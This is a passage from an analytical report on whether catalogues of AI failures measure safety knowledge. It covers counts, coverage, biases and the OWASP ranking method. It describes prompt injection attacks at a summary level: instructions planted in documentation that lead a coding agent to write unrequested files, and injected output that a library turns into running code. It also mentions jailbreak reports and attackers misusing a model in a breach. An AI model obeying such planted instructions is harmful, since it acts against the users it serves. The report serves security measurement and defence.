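# Catalogues of AI failures as measures of safety knowledge

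## Why finding a failure can look like losing ground, and what the catalogues record

Catalogues of AI failures are public lists and databases of how artificial intelligence systems fail or are attacked. The best known are MITRE ATLAS, which describes methods of attack; the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks risks in software built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots); the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID); and the AI Incident Database. Much of their form comes from software security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has numbered publicly known flaws since 1999. Developers use the catalogues to learn what to test for and defend against. It is less clear whether the catalogues can also be used to measure how much people know about AI safety.

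Suppose a developer's list of known, unfixed problems in its AI system has ten entries. Testers spend a month on the system and find five more, bringing the list to fifteen. The system itself hasn't changed, and the developer can now fix these five problems, warn users about them or watch for them. But anyone who treats the length of the list as a safety score will conclude that the system got 50 per cent worse.

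If the system had 40 problems all along, the testers raised the number known from 10 to 15, or from 25 to 37.5 per cent of the total, and the number undiscovered fell from 30 to 25. But no developer knows the true total. If it were 400, the same five finds would raise the known share from only 2.5 to 3.75 per cent, and the list of known problems would be identical.

The list of fifteen entries would also look the same if an update had introduced the five problems. A failure is pre-existing if earlier versions of the system also had it, and new if a change in the system or its use introduced it. The system has become worse if the five failures are new, but if they are pre-existing, it is the same system and is now better understood. Even finding a pre-existing failure carries a risk, since publishing it makes it available to attackers as well as to the people who would repair it.

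The growth of a failure catalogue may be at least partly good news if the catalogue can serve as a store of knowledge, though the obvious reading is that it counts defects. Much depends on what a single entry represents, which varies greatly between catalogues.

### One attack, four terms

Prompt injection is the attack that comes up most often in these catalogues. SC Media, in *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds*, defines it as user input that alters a model's intended behaviour. It works because an LLM receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document or web page the system fetches all as text. Programmers can write a database query so that nothing a user types will run as a command, but a language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, as the security vendor Cyron Intel points out in *The OWASP LLM Top 10, Explained*.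 In a direct injection the attacker types the rogue instructions, while in an indirect one the attacker hides them in a document, email or web page for somebody else's AI system to read.

In April 2025, an indirect prompt injection flaw became public in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent (a language model that can act on files and tools as well as write text). AVID's *Database* lists it as an arbitrary file write through a prompt injection from malicious documentation, and the flaw also has the CVE number CVE-2025-32018. An attacker plants instructions in a documentation page, a programmer points the agent at that page, and the agent writes a file that the programmer didn't ask for.

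A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. Here, the model obeys instructions in material it should only read, a failure mode that many other products share. A vulnerability is a failure mode that someone can exploit to cause harm. In this case it belongs to Cursor, whose agent could write files and could be directed by an outsider. A technique, as ATLAS uses the term, is a described method by which an attacker pursues a goal against an AI system. Planting instructions where an agent will fetch them is a technique, and it works against any product with the same weakness. An incident is one event in which a system caused or nearly caused harm. The Cursor entry describes a flaw and lists no victim, so it is not an incident. If an attacker had used the flaw to damage ten programmers' files on ten separate occasions, there would be ten incidents involving one vulnerability.

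The catalogues use "vulnerability" more broadly or more narrowly than this report does. The CVE programme defines it as an exploitable weakness in a product that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* also includes unintentional failures, such as demographic bias in a dataset or a model's sensitivity to small changes in its input. A biased dataset can therefore be a vulnerability in AVID even if no attacker is involved, while in this report it is a failure mode.

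### What an entry holds, and how it gets in

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of attacks on ordinary computer networks. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the public repository behind the ATLAS website, holds four main kinds of object. A tactic is an attacker's aim at some stage of an attack, such as getting a first foothold. A technique is a way of achieving that aim. A mitigation is a security concept or class of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. A case study describes one attack or exercise from start to finish. In one case study, attackers defeated a facial recognition system at a foreign tax authority and caused losses of over $77 million. MITRE (2023) cites this case as a reason to take the subject seriously.

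ATLAS accepts evidence of different strengths. Its case studies come from real attacks or from realistic red-team exercises, in which a friendly team plays the attacker, according to MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024). Techniques can be included on weaker evidence. Since 2025 each has carried a maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence behind it: "feasible" if someone has shown the technique to work in research, "demonstrated" if a red team has made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. ATT&CK excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs and anything that only red teams have done, according to MITRE's *Contribute* page for that catalogue. A technique shown to work only in a university laboratory can therefore enter ATLAS but not ATT&CK. The looser rule is more useful for learning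 what could go wrong, provided that the labels stay attached.

Outsiders may propose techniques, mitigations and case studies through the ATLAS website, and MITRE decides which to include. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits sixteen companies with contributions to the latest round of additions, among them Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. These companies see many attacks, but their contributions presumably reflect the systems they run and sell.

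The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs is much smaller, with ten entries. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for a similar list about web applications, and its GenAI Security Project publishes the LLM list. The current version dates from August 2026. Each entry describes a risk, some attack scenarios and some mitigations, as Real Python explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The ranking runs from prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (an AI system with more tools or permissions than its job requires) down to improper output handling. Nobody submits individual flaws to this list. According to OWASP (2026), hundreds of experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and the project checked their judgement against records of real incidents. The list stays at ten entries however much researchers learn about LLM failures, so the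 editors can add a new kind of risk only by dropping, merging or widening an old one.

CVE, at the other extreme, keeps one record for each flaw, so that suppliers, researchers and customers can be sure they are talking about the same vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations assign the numbers. Many are suppliers who number flaws in their own products; others are open-source projects, research groups and national response teams. MITRE is the programme's secretariat. A person who finds a flaw asks the authority whose scope fits best, often the supplier, and that authority decides first whether to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme must judge the case and, if it agrees that there is a vulnerability, have someone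 else assign the number.

A CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public source. It should also name the versions that contain a fix. Flaws that a supplier could fix independently should get separate numbers, while a flaw in code that several products share should get one. An authority cannot reject a flaw merely because the technology is AI, but deciding what counts as a fix raises the question of how well the rules suit models that learn their behaviour from data.

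Two of the admission rules are directly relevant to the puzzle of the fifteen problems. Authorities should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, so a number means that a flaw is publicly known, not that it will be repaired. They also may not number a flaw that nobody has disclosed or expects to disclose. A supplier that finds forty flaws in its own product would therefore add forty records to the catalogue by publishing them all, but might add none if it repaired them quietly.

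The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) uses the same CVE numbers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, runs the database and adds details such as severity scores and standardised product names to published CVE records. A flaw enters the NVD through CVE, so the two have the same admission rule.

AVID, which the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs, brings the numbered record to AI failures in general. Its maintainers conceived it as a place where practitioners share evaluations of widely used models and datasets, and it has two kinds of record. A "vulnerability" describes a failure mode that recurs; a "report" documents one occurrence of it, with evidence. The example that AVID gives in its documentation is gender bias in bert-base-uncased, an early language model from Google. The bias has one vulnerability record, and two reports measure it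 in separate contexts with different metrics and datasets. Reports also differ in how much evidence stands behind them:

- an issue rests on one sample or a handful;
- an advisory is a qualitative judgement from several incidents;
- a measurement comes with data and a metric;
- a detection is a measurement that passes a critical threshold or a statistical test.

This is a sensible design, but only half of it is currently in use. AVID's maintainers note that the definition of an AI vulnerability is still evolving, and in the current release they have published reports but no new vulnerability records. The first 58 reports for 2026 all have CVE numbers, including the one for the Cursor flaw, and many concern ordinary software faults in AI tools, such as a missing permission check. The next sixty or more are mostly jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), with names like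 "Haiku of Love" and "Fortune Cookie Simulator". A long run of results from Garak, an automated scanner, follows, with each entry covering one of the scanner's probes against the same model, Kimi K2. All of these reports have the same sort of identifier. Each records an occurrence, so without the vulnerability records readers have to work out for themselves which ones share a failure mode.

The AI Incident Database takes harm as its starting point. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs it so that researchers and developers can, in the words of its *About* page, "mitigate or avoid repeated bad outcomes". Anyone may submit an event, and the organisers encourage people to submit when in doubt, but Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, does much of the work. On the leaderboard he has 902 new incidents, and the next entry, "Anonymous", has 156.

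In this database, unlike in AVID, a "report" is a source document such as a news story or court filing. Editors attach reports to an incident record, which briefly describes one event and lists its date, the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the systems involved. In their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) give editors five questions to settle before creating a record: whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether the system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. Editors treat a later lawsuit or apology as part of the original event.

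By this test most research findings stay out of the incident list. Atherton and McGregor class a paper showing that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack as an "issue", and their guide excludes by default benchmark failures and security demonstrations in which nobody came to harm. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, the database's founders McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) described a backlog of issues that had built up in the review queue over two years, and argued that these too advance human understanding of where AI could do harm. Under the guide's rule on near misses, editors can record an event in which a robot runs wild and a bystander cuts the power, but they usually do not record one in which the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. There are good editorial reasons for this rule, but it means that safeguards that work tend to leave no record.

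These rules also change. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, a set of rules that grows as editors meet new cases, partly because computer scientists have never agreed on what counts as artificial intelligence.

The differences are easiest to see with a single example, such as a newly discovered prompt injection flaw, much like Cursor's, in a product on public sale.

| Catalogue | Researchers demonstrate the flaw and publish it | An attacker then uses it on a victim |
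|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Usually nothing, since the technique is already there; perhaps a case study, if the demonstration was realistic enough | Perhaps a case study |
| OWASP Top 10 | Nothing | At most a change of rank or wording in the next edition |
| CVE and NVD | One number | Nothing more, since one flaw keeps one number |
| AVID | One report, possibly several | Possibly another report |
| AI Incident Database | An issue | One incident |

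CVE and AVID record failures when someone discovers them, while the incident list records only failures that have caused harm. A rise in the incident list is therefore hard to read as good news unless the events were happening anyway and editors have become better at finding them.

### Four ways to turn a catalogue into a measure

Judging by their stated aims, none of these organisations set out to measure progress. MITRE developed ATLAS to raise awareness of threats to AI systems and improve readiness for them. The OWASP list is meant to help developers and security staff decide what to work on first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. CVE provides common names for flaws, and AVID provides a structure for sharing evaluations.

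The AI Incident Database comes nearest to having a testable aim. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the database's goal as making similar incidents less likely to recur. But measuring that likelihood requires a count of the systems in use, which a collection of public reports does not provide. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safety mitigations among the uses of incident data, along with finding novel risks and pricing insurance. Others may fairly use the data this way. People often get good measurements from records kept for another purpose, though they also inherit whatever the record-keepers chose to leave out.

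There are four candidate measures. The simplest is the count of entries, which rises from ten to fifteen in the opening example. Coverage is the share of a stated set of failures that a catalogue, test suite or defence addresses. If the developer's test suite checks for eight of the ten known problems and none of the five new ones, its coverage of known problems drops from 80 to 53 per cent even though the suite has not changed.

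A record's resolution status shows how far a failure has been dealt with, from open to verified as fixed. Suppose the developer had fixed 20 of the 30 problems it had found. Finding five more would lower the resolved share to 20 in 35. The catalogues differ in how they record fixes. CVE records should list fixed versions, and the AI Incident Database can attach a response to an incident. ATLAS links each mitigation to a technique, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a particular product has adopted the defence.

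Time to mitigation is the time from the discovery of a failure to a stated point at which it counts as mitigated. An average over problems already fixed would not change on the day the testers report their five failures, so it is the only one of the four measures that does not immediately penalise or reward them. However, it requires two dates for every failure, and AVID's public list gives only the date of the report.

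## What a count of catalogued failures measures

A count of entries is the easiest measure to take from a catalogue, but at least five things can move it: how many failures exist, what share of them people find, what share of those findings someone publishes, what share of the published findings a catalogue's editors admit, and how many entries the editors make out of each failure. As a rough model, the count is the product of the five:

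entries = failures × share found × share published × share admitted × entries per failure

Suppose a class of AI products has 400 failures. Researchers find a quarter of them (100) and publish 40 per cent of what they find (40). Editors admit half of those to a catalogue and give them one entry each, so the catalogue has 20 entries. A year later it has 40. The products may have got worse and now have 800 failures. But the count would also have doubled with no change in the products if researchers had found half of the failures or published 80 per cent of their findings, or if editors had admitted every published failure or given each admitted failure two entries.

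Several factors can also change at once and cancel out. If the number of failures doubled while the share found fell by half, the catalogue would still have 20 entries. To learn about one factor from the total, a reader needs to know how the other four changed.

### Four biases in vulnerability statistics

Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, complained that academics, journalists and security companies routinely drew conclusions from vulnerability databases without knowing how the databases worked. They thought the worst misuse was comparing the totals for two competing products and declaring one more secure. Christey, at MITRE, and Martin, at the Open Security Foundation, both maintained large databases of this kind. They described four biases that affect the numbers at stages from a researcher's choice of target to the published statistic.

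Selection bias comes from what people choose to examine, and how. In August 2008 one researcher used a simple but effective method to look for symlink flaws, in which a program carelessly follows a file that points to another file. He found so many that he caused a spike in ten years of data on that type of flaw. From 2012 two researchers similarly raised the total for one product. Databases add their own selection bias because none has the staff to monitor every place where people publish flaws. A close parallel in AI is AVID's long run of results from the scanner Garak, all about the model Kimi K2. Ranking models by their number of AVID reports would probably put Kimi K2 among the worst, because somebody scanned it and submitted the results.

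Publication bias occurs when flaws that someone has found are never made public. One prominent researcher published many flaws in SCADA systems, which control industrial equipment, then stopped because keeping the details private gave his new business an advantage. Christey and Martin expected journalists to write about the change in SCADA totals without mentioning him. They also counted a database's own refusal to publish as publication bias. The AI Incident Database leaves out most security demonstrations, so fifty successful demonstrations against a chatbot could leave its incident count at zero. Reporting laws, however, can raise totals. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that a new European reporting duty began in September 2026. If it leads companies to disclose more, totals could rise even though the software is no worse.

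Christey and Martin coined the term abstraction bias for differences in how finely databases split their entries. One database may give ten flaws ten identifiers while another gives them a single shared one, and they considered this the most common source of trouble for analysts. Mozilla, for example, has covered many fixes in its Firefox browser with few CVE numbers. The OWASP list is an extreme case in AI because its editors keep it at ten entries. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) describes how they expanded prompt injection to include instructions hidden in images or audio, and data and model poisoning to include the corruption of a model through fine-tuning (extra training after the main run). A registry might have listed these additions as several new entries.

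Measurement bias covers errors in how people verify, score and classify a flaw. When a report is vague, analysts often assume the worst possible impact, which makes the flaw look more severe. Suppliers may understate severity instead. With AI systems, classification is probably the harder problem, since one attack can involve several categories. CVE-2025-68664 is a flaw in LangChain Core, a library for building LLM applications. According to insidejob (2026), a small security site, an attacker uses prompt injection to make the model place malicious data in certain fields of its response, and LangChain then converts that data into running code. The site lists the flaw under insecure output handling, but an editor could as reasonably list it under prompt injection, where the attack begins. If the catalogue allows only one category per flaw, the editor's choice determines which category's count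 goes up.

Christey and Martin still thought that accurate vulnerability statistics were possible, though very difficult to produce, and that analysts should state the limits of their data.

### The growth of ATLAS

When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, the catalogue had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques (more specific forms of a technique) and 13 case studies. By data version 5.0.0, in September 2025, it had more than twice as many of each. The most recent totals in the table below come from third parties that disagree about which release they describe. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide that cites MITRE's changelog, gives them for version 5.1.0 (November 2025), while insidejob's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) gives the same totals for version 5.4.0 (February 2026). These totals are best treated as provisional, and MITRE has probably added more entries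 since.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 or February 2026 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

The number of techniques and sub-techniques rose from 47 to 112 in the first 51 months, or about 1.3 a month. MITRE added the next 28 in two to five months, depending on which third-party source identifies the release correctly, or about 6 to 14 a month. Attackers are unlikely to have become five or ten times as inventive in the autumn of 2025.

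MITRE imported 14 of the catalogue's original 16 tactics from ATT&CK, along with several techniques that the case studies used, so the starting total included methods that defenders of ordinary networks already knew well, not just new knowledge about AI.

Some of the later growth comes from new kinds of system. The September 2025 release added techniques against AI agents, which were rare when ATLAS began. MITRE developed these techniques with a new contributor, Zenity, a security company that works on agents. It is hard to tell how many of the entries Zenity discovered and how many were familiar attacks that it described for a new setting.

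Contributors' effort seems to have greatly affected the number of entries in ATLAS. MITRE (2026) reports that one project, Secure AI, helped to develop or expand ATLAS with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The whole catalogue had about that many techniques and sub-techniques at its launch. The project brought in many companies, and a company that studies attacks on its own systems for the first time can add entries about methods that attackers have used for years.

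The release schedule explains less. MITRE updated ATLAS in three months of 2022, four of 2023, three of 2024 and five of the first ten months of 2025. More frequent releases publish entries sooner but don't create them, and a modest rise in frequency could not by itself produce such a large jump in monthly additions. Some updates also change very little, such as the one in October 2021, which added two case studies and no techniques, according to MITRE (2021).

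Reorganising a catalogue can also change its totals. ATLAS went from 16 tactics to 15 and back to 16, which doesn't show that attackers' aims changed. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". The split did not reflect any new behaviour by attackers.

The evidence therefore suggests that agents and organised contributions are the main causes of the recent acceleration, but it doesn't show exactly how much of it each caused. Working that out would require knowing when each technique was first published or used, as well as when MITRE added it. If a researcher demonstrated an attack in 2019 and MITRE added it in 2025, the new entry records an older discovery. Sorting techniques by the earlier date would show the pace of discovery much more accurately.

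The maturity labels that MITRE introduced in version 5.0.0 grade the evidence that an attack works, not how well anyone understands how to stop it. An attack that researchers have shown only in a laboratory would be labelled "feasible" even if nobody knew how to prevent it. An attack that worked once against a real company in 2022 would be labelled "realized" even if every supplier had since fixed the vulnerability, although the first attack is the greater gap in defenders' knowledge.

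A change of label is also an ambiguous sign of progress. When a technique goes from "demonstrated" to "realized", people have better evidence about it because someone has suffered an attack. The labels do make the total easier to interpret. Cunningham and Dotter note that ATLAS now has a filter for them, and counting only the "realized" techniques gives a lower bound on the number of methods used in real attacks. A similar scale for mitigations, running from a laboratory result to a defence that has held against real attackers, would come closer to measuring safety knowledge.

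### AVID's 277 new reports

AVID's maintainers changed the scope of the database and added 277 reports, so its growth in 2026 mostly reflects what they decided to collect.

Fifty-eight of AVID's entries, about a fifth of the total, have CVE numbers. Including them makes AVID more useful because people can look up flaws in AI tools in one place. But these flaws were already on public record when AVID added them, so adding AVID's total to CVE's would count them twice.

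The sixty or so jailbreak prompts may represent as many separate lessons, or only a few about how a model's safety training fails when a user wraps a forbidden request in a poem or a game. The number of scanner results can grow even more easily. Running Garak's probes on ten more models could yield ten times as many entries for little more than the price of the computing time, even if nobody were trying to inflate the total.

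If an editor went through all 277 reports and found that they described 30 failure modes, 20 of them already well known, the same release could count as adding 277 reports, 30 failure modes, or 10 failure modes that were not already well known. The last figure would be the one to use for discovery. AVID's vulnerability records could show which reports describe the same failure mode, but somebody would have to group the reports, which takes more judgement than importing results.

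### The OWASP vote and the incident record

Until 2026 the OWASP list was based only on practitioners' votes. To check the vote for the new edition, the project leads collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to sort them. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records had enough detail to sort, which leaves 1,075, about 14 per cent, that did not.

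The leads gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. They wanted a weighting in which the data could move an entry when it differed greatly from the vote, but one noisy year could not overturn practitioners' judgement. Wilson said this was the first time in three years of making the list that there had been enough data to affect the result.

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | How the vote and the incident data compared |
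|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote; outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) | 10 | 6 | The vote drove the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote; near the top on incidents |

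A weighted average of ranks would not have produced this list. If prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh on incidents, its average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, at about second on both, would average about 2 and rank above it. The leads must have combined the two sources in some other way, perhaps with scores or tiers, and the method of combining them can affect the order as much as the weights do.

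A record from a vulnerability database may describe a flaw that nobody has ever used against a victim, and such a flaw is not an incident. The same OWASP project's round-up of exploits from 1 January to 11 April 2026 covers eight major incidents, according to Claw Times (2026). In one, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate part of a breach of Mexican government agencies. Eight and 7,714 are both reasonable totals for documents with different purposes, but the difference shows how much a count depends on the rule for including entries.

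OWASP attributes the low incident count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". It argues that teams fight the attack so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database, so the total understates the risk. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary from a company that sells security testing, treats the low count as evidence that the defences are working. This is plausible, because prompt injection is the oldest and best-known attack specific to LLMs, and security teams do spend money on it. But other causes would produce the same low count.

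Imagine that a year's records include 50 prompt injection incidents. Here are four ways to arrive at that figure:

- Attackers try 10,000 times and defences stop all but 1 per cent. Half of the 100 successes become public.
- Attackers try 10,000 times and succeed in 10 per cent of cases, but only 5 per cent of the 1,000 successes become public.
- Attackers have the same 1,000 successes and half become public, but the classifiers put nine-tenths of those in other categories.
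- Attackers try only 1,000 times, perhaps because easier methods are available. They succeed 100 times, and half of the successes become public.

OWASP gives the first of these explanations. A company that accepted it would keep its present defences, but in the second or third situation the company would suffer ten times as many successful attacks as in the first.

The result for sensitive information disclosure is a reason to doubt that defence explains everything. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks, yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that the vote and the incident data agree on that risk. If defenders' efforts lower the incident count for prompt injection, they should have a similar effect on the count for disclosure. A more natural explanation may be that prompt injection is a method, while disclosure is an outcome. When an attacker's hidden instruction makes an assistant reveal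 a customer list, the company and the press can see that the list has leaked, but they may never learn about the instruction. A classifier working from their account would put the case under disclosure. The LangChain flaw is similarly hard to classify, even with its mechanism fully known.

Admission rules also lead catalogues to undercount prompt injection. A CVE record must name an affected product, so a flaw in a publicly sold code editor is easier to record than one in an assistant that a bank built for its own staff. The AI Incident Database normally requires harm or a credible near miss. Neither will usually record an attack that fooled the model but did no damage because the model had no access to anything valuable. Such cases may be common, since OWASP's main advice for 2026 is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit the damage they can do. Wilson told ReversingLabs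 that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, successful defences are mostly in the software around the model, and a low incident count is not evidence that models have become harder to fool.

Misinformation ranked near the top in OWASP's incident data but near the bottom in its vote. The leads sided with the data and concluded that practitioners underestimate the risk, because a false answer can now trigger an action by another program. For prompt injection, they sided with the vote and concluded that the data understate the risk. Both conclusions could be correct, but misinformation is also unusually easy to notice and report, since the person who receives a false answer can often check it and no attacker is trying to hide. To decide whether to trust the vote or the data in each case, the leads needed evidence from outside both, and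 an explanation based on defenders' effort is not enough.

The easiest useful test would be to have people read a random sample of the 6,639 classified records and allow several labels for each. If prompt injection appeared as a step in many cases that the classifiers had put in other categories, much of the gap would disappear. The same readers could also check a sample of the 1,075 discarded records, in case attacks on models are more likely than other failures to be described in little detail.

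Measuring under-reporting requires private data. Firms that investigate breaches and insurers that pay for them could disclose in confidence how many prompt injection cases they handled and how many became public. To measure the effect of defences, researchers would need logs of attempted attacks from the companies that run AI systems, and red-team tests of the same systems. If red teams often succeeded against systems with few recorded incidents, defences would be a poor explanation for the low number of incidents. Researchers could also compare methods of attack. Invicti describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so if defences keep incidents down, a larger share of attempts through those media should succeed.

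Until somebody collects such data, the OWASP exercise suggests only that practitioners are much more concerned about prompt injection than its low count in public records would predict. That low count doesn't show that the risk is small or that the defences work.

### When the catalogue cannot keep up

Even a count that includes every published flaw can become harder to use if nobody has time to analyse the records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to try to add details to every CVE record in its National Vulnerability Database, but on 15 April 2026 it announced that it was giving up that aim (NIST, 2026). CVE submissions had risen by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST's staff had added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in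 any earlier year, but were still falling behind.

NIST now gives priority to flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software officially defined as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). All other CVE records still appear in the NVD, but with the lowest priority and no schedule for analysis. Users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record. NIST also moved the unanalysed records it had published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, so the backlog shrank largely because records were relabelled.

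This decision does not change the total number of records in the NVD, but it affects many statistics drawn from them. Suppose an analyst counts flaws in AI software by searching the standardised product names that NIST adds. In one year there are 1,000 such flaws, all with product names. In the next there are 1,300, but only 30 per cent meet the new criteria, so the search finds 390. The analyst reports a fall of 61 per cent when the true number rose by 30 per cent. Such a search could be particularly likely to miss flaws in new AI tools, since a product that a small company released last month may not yet be in government use or meet the definition of critical software.

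NIST used to give every flaw its own severity score, but it will no longer routinely do so when the organisation that submitted the record has already provided one. That organisation is often the supplier, and Christey and Martin had warned that suppliers may underestimate the severity of their own flaws. A fall in average severity after April 2026 could therefore come from the change in who scores the flaws.

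NIST's decision is a sensible response to limited staff, and the agency acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. For anyone measuring AI failures, the decision also creates a break in the data in April 2026. Comparisons between the periods before and after that date should use the original CVE records, or only the groups of flaws that NIST analysed in full in both periods.

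### What a count can support

A total is most useful as a minimum. If ATLAS lists 84 techniques, MITRE's editors have found evidence for at least 84 methods of attack, at the level of detail they chose. A developer can check which ones apply to its own system. One well-documented entry is also enough to refute a claim that an attack is impossible. Neither use depends on knowing how many failures remain undiscovered.

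Counts also measure workload well. NIST could see that records were arriving faster than its staff could analyse them without knowing whether software was getting worse. Similarly, a company that receives 300 reports a month and can investigate 200 knows it has too few staff to investigate them all, whatever the reports contain.

To compare failure counts over time, an analyst should use records from one source, apply the same inclusion rule to all of them, group them into failure modes at a fixed level of detail, and report how much effort went into finding them. If the inclusion rule changed, the analyst has to apply the new rule to the old records or end the comparison at the date of the change. Comparing two products requires that people put similar effort into finding failures in both, which is almost never the case in public catalogues.

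The developer whose list of problems grew from ten to fifteen needs to do little extra work. The testers can record their hours, check that the five new entries are not variants of the original ten, and try each one on last year's version of the system. If all five also occur there, the developer can say that 400 hours of testing revealed five distinct failures that users had been exposed to for at least a year.

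## Coverage, and the set it is measured against

Coverage sets a count against a total, so it looks like a better measure of knowledge than the count alone. But people use the word for at least four different ratios. Take a catalogue of 50 failures and a company that works from it:

| Ratio | What it divides | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence coverage | Catalogued failures that the company's defences address, out of all catalogued failures | 30 of 50 | 60% |
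| Test coverage | Catalogued failures that the company's tests exercise, out of all catalogued failures | 45 of 50 | 90% |
| Classification coverage | Observed failures that fit an entry in the catalogue, out of all observed failures | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Completeness | Failures that the catalogue contains, out of all failures, known and unknown | 50 of 200 | 25% |

This company could truthfully advertise 90 per cent coverage even though its catalogue lacks three-quarters of the 200 failures. People can count both numbers in the other ratios, but they can only estimate completeness, because nobody has found all 200 failures.

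### Green squares

Defence coverage has been measured for longest with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue. Security teams colour a chart of its techniques, green for those their tools can detect and red for the rest, and report the green share as their coverage. Virkud, Inam and colleagues report in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that 57 per cent of security professionals in a 2020 survey used ATT&CK to judge their security products. They also found at least 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising.

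To see whether the green share means much, Virkud and colleagues examined the October 2022 detection rules of three commercial products. Each rule searches for signs of one behaviour, such as a command that wipes a computer's event logs, and the vendor tags the rule with the matching ATT&CK technique. Of the 191 techniques then in the catalogue, Carbon Black had rules for 105 (55 per cent), Splunk for 100 (52 per cent) and Elastic for 92 (48 per cent). When the researchers removed rules that the vendors rated as low or medium risk, which busy analysts are less likely to follow up, coverage fell to 25 or 26 per cent.

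None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Rules for some of these would set off too many false alarms. Other techniques happen where the products can't monitor them, such as on social media, or can be recognised only by someone who knows the customer's network. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a product is poor. Excluding all 53 techniques as undetectable would raise Carbon Black's coverage from 55 to 76 per cent without any new rules. However, that would exclude too many, because Sigma, a crowdsourced set of rules, covered 151 techniques and so must have had rules for at least 13 of the 53.

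Virkud and colleagues also looked at 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two rule sets mentioned by name. They found vendors tagging the same threat with different techniques. Two products can therefore detect the same attack but be counted as covering different techniques. A customer who bought both would see more techniques covered on the chart, but might be no better protected than with one. The researchers concluded that ATT&CK coverage is a poor measure of what a product can detect.

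MITRE's own staff have since tried to improve on the charts. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counted how many rules each of four public rule sets had for each technique. This is more informative than a colour, though ten rules may all detect the same thing. Feffer's *Beyond the Heatmap* (2026) goes further by dividing each technique into "implementations", or behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out. For example, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program on a schedule can use PowerShell, edit the Registry, call a built-in command or supply a task file. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8, but its chart would show the same green square as the chart of a company that detects all eight. A company that detects one implementation of each of ten such techniques would have 100 per cent coverage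 by technique and 12.5 per cent by implementation.

Feffer adds two measures of quality. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid triggering the rule, and precision is how well the rule separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for one malicious file name may be very precise but not robust, because the attacker can rename the file. MITRE applied the method to the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon and found that high technique coverage can mask gaps in implementation coverage, according to the summary in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*.

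The same approach would suit AI systems. A company with any filter against prompt injection can colour that square green, but a filter that catches instructions in an email may miss them in an image or when they are worded differently. Reporting 2/8 would be more honest than reporting green, but the list would still grow. Feffer's team compiled its implementations from ATT&CK's examples and a public library of attack tests, using a language model to break them into steps, so the eight are only the ones the team identified. If somebody finds a ninth, coverage drops from 25 to 22 per cent.

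### What public benchmarks test

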